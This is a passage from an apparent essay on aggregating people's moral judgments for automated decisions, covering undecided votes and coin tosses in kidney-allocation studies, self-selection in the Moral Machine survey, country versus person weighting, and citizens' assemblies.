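May's theorem treats an indifferent vote as zero, which amounts to leaving it out. An alternative is to give half a vote to each side. Under majority rule the two methods always produce the same winner, because splitting a vote equally leaves the lead unchanged. They can differ under a supermajority threshold. With 60 votes for a change, 28 against and 12 undecided, the change has 68% support if we leave out the undecided votes and 66% if we split them, so it meets a two-thirds requirement only if we leave them out.

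Neither method reliably reproduces what people choose when forced to. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which X wins a forced vote by 10 to 6. When the same people may say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided, so Y wins.

In a pilot study, two groups considered 15 choices between kidney patients. One group, of 60 people, had to choose, and gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patients. The other group, of 62, could also ask for a coin toss. It cast 581 votes for the more popular patients, 74 for the less popular and 275 for a coin toss. Leaving out the coin tosses gives the more popular patients 89%, and splitting them evenly gives 77%. To match the forced group, about 71% of the coin tosses would have to go to the more popular patients, so the undecided seem to lean the same way as everyone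 else. The size of the lead therefore depends on the method, but the study doesn't show that the winner often does, because the more popular patients were far ahead overall however the votes are counted.

Some coin tosses are better understood as votes for a third option. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather toss a coin if they can. If a hospital treated those coin tosses as abstentions, a minority would decide that one drink a week should determine who gets the kidney. If it counted the coin toss as an option, the majority would get the lottery it prefers, but this would violate May's decisiveness condition.

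People ask for a coin toss for different reasons. In a second study, no single explanation fitted all the participants. Some seemed undecided when the patients were closely matched, and others when both had a strong claim. A ballot could therefore ask which option people lean towards and, separately, whether they would rather leave it to chance. The first answer could guide a car with failed brakes, and a hospital could use both.

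### Who votes, and as what

Even when people's answers are steady and decided, the people answering can be unrepresentative of the population. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part. Suppose again that 52% of a population favour A, but A's supporters are 10% less likely than B's to visit the website. B's expected share of the answers is then 50.6%, and with a million answers B is almost certain to win even though most of the population favour A. Reweighting the answers by age, sex or country helps only if those characteristics account for the difference in who visits.

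Each visitor also answered few questions. A session of 13 dilemmas includes two about age. If visitors waver as often as people did on the hard kidney dilemmas, about 14% of the time, only 74% of them will give their usual answer to both. This is a bigger problem for models of individuals than for a count of millions. Boerstler and colleagues also caution that the rates may differ for driverless cars. Longer surveys give steadier estimates, but fewer people finish them. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in Boerstler and colleagues' main study answered all 600 questions, so long surveys may mainly represent people with the patience to finish.

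Researchers must also decide whether to give each person or each country one vote. Suppose 70% of a country of ten million favour A, while 60% of each of two countries of one million favour B. Overall, 65% of the people favour A, but B wins by two countries to one. With many countries of equal size, an option can win with the support of little more than a quarter of the people, if it narrowly wins just over half of the countries and has almost no support in the rest.

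Whether to give equal weight to each country or to each person depends on what the vote is for. If votes are evidence of what is right, there is some reason to weight countries equally, because hearing from another culture may add more than hearing from another million people in the same culture. National borders are only a rough guide to cultures, though. If the vote is meant to settle a disagreement fairly, it is hard to justify giving someone more influence because they live in a small country.

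### Talking before voting

Discussion before a vote could help with several of these problems. People can ask for missing facts, notice that they have overlooked a priority, and consider whole policies instead of single cases. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a subject and tries to agree on a policy, combined with interviews like its own. Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to describe how a decision rule should and should not behave. A program would then ask for their reasons and reinterpret earlier answers whenever a new priority came up.

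Both the kidney interviews and the work of List and co-authors on organised deliberation suggest that discussion changes people's views, but neither shows that the new views are better. Discussion can also put pressure on dissenters, as the minority's wavering in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests. An assembly could reduce this pressure by having members write down their views before a show of hands.

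Assemblies are also small. When 52% of the public favour A, a random group of 101 people who make no errors will still choose B 34% of the time. A survey of 1,001 people who get one answer in ten wrong will choose B only 16% of the time. If discussion only makes people's answers steadier, a large survey is the better choice. An assembly is better, despite its size, if discussion corrects mistakes that most of the public share, since a larger survey would repeat them. A city could also ask an assembly to work out two complete policies and then let everyone vote on them.
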